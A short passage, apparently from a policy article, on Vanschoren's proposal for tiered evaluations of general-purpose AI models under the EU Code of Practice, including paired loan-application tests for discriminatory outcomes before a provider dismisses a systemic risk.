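Inexpensive initial tests could reduce the conflict. Vanschoren proposes running them on all general-purpose models, followed by more demanding tests for models that are especially capable or show warning signs. A provider could use the same method to decide which risks to treat as systemic. Before rejecting discrimination as a systemic risk, for example, it could run 10,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The Code already provides for lighter evaluations like this, but only for risks that the provider has identified as systemic.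 If providers also had to run them before rejecting a risk, the AI Office could examine test results as well as the provider's reasons.
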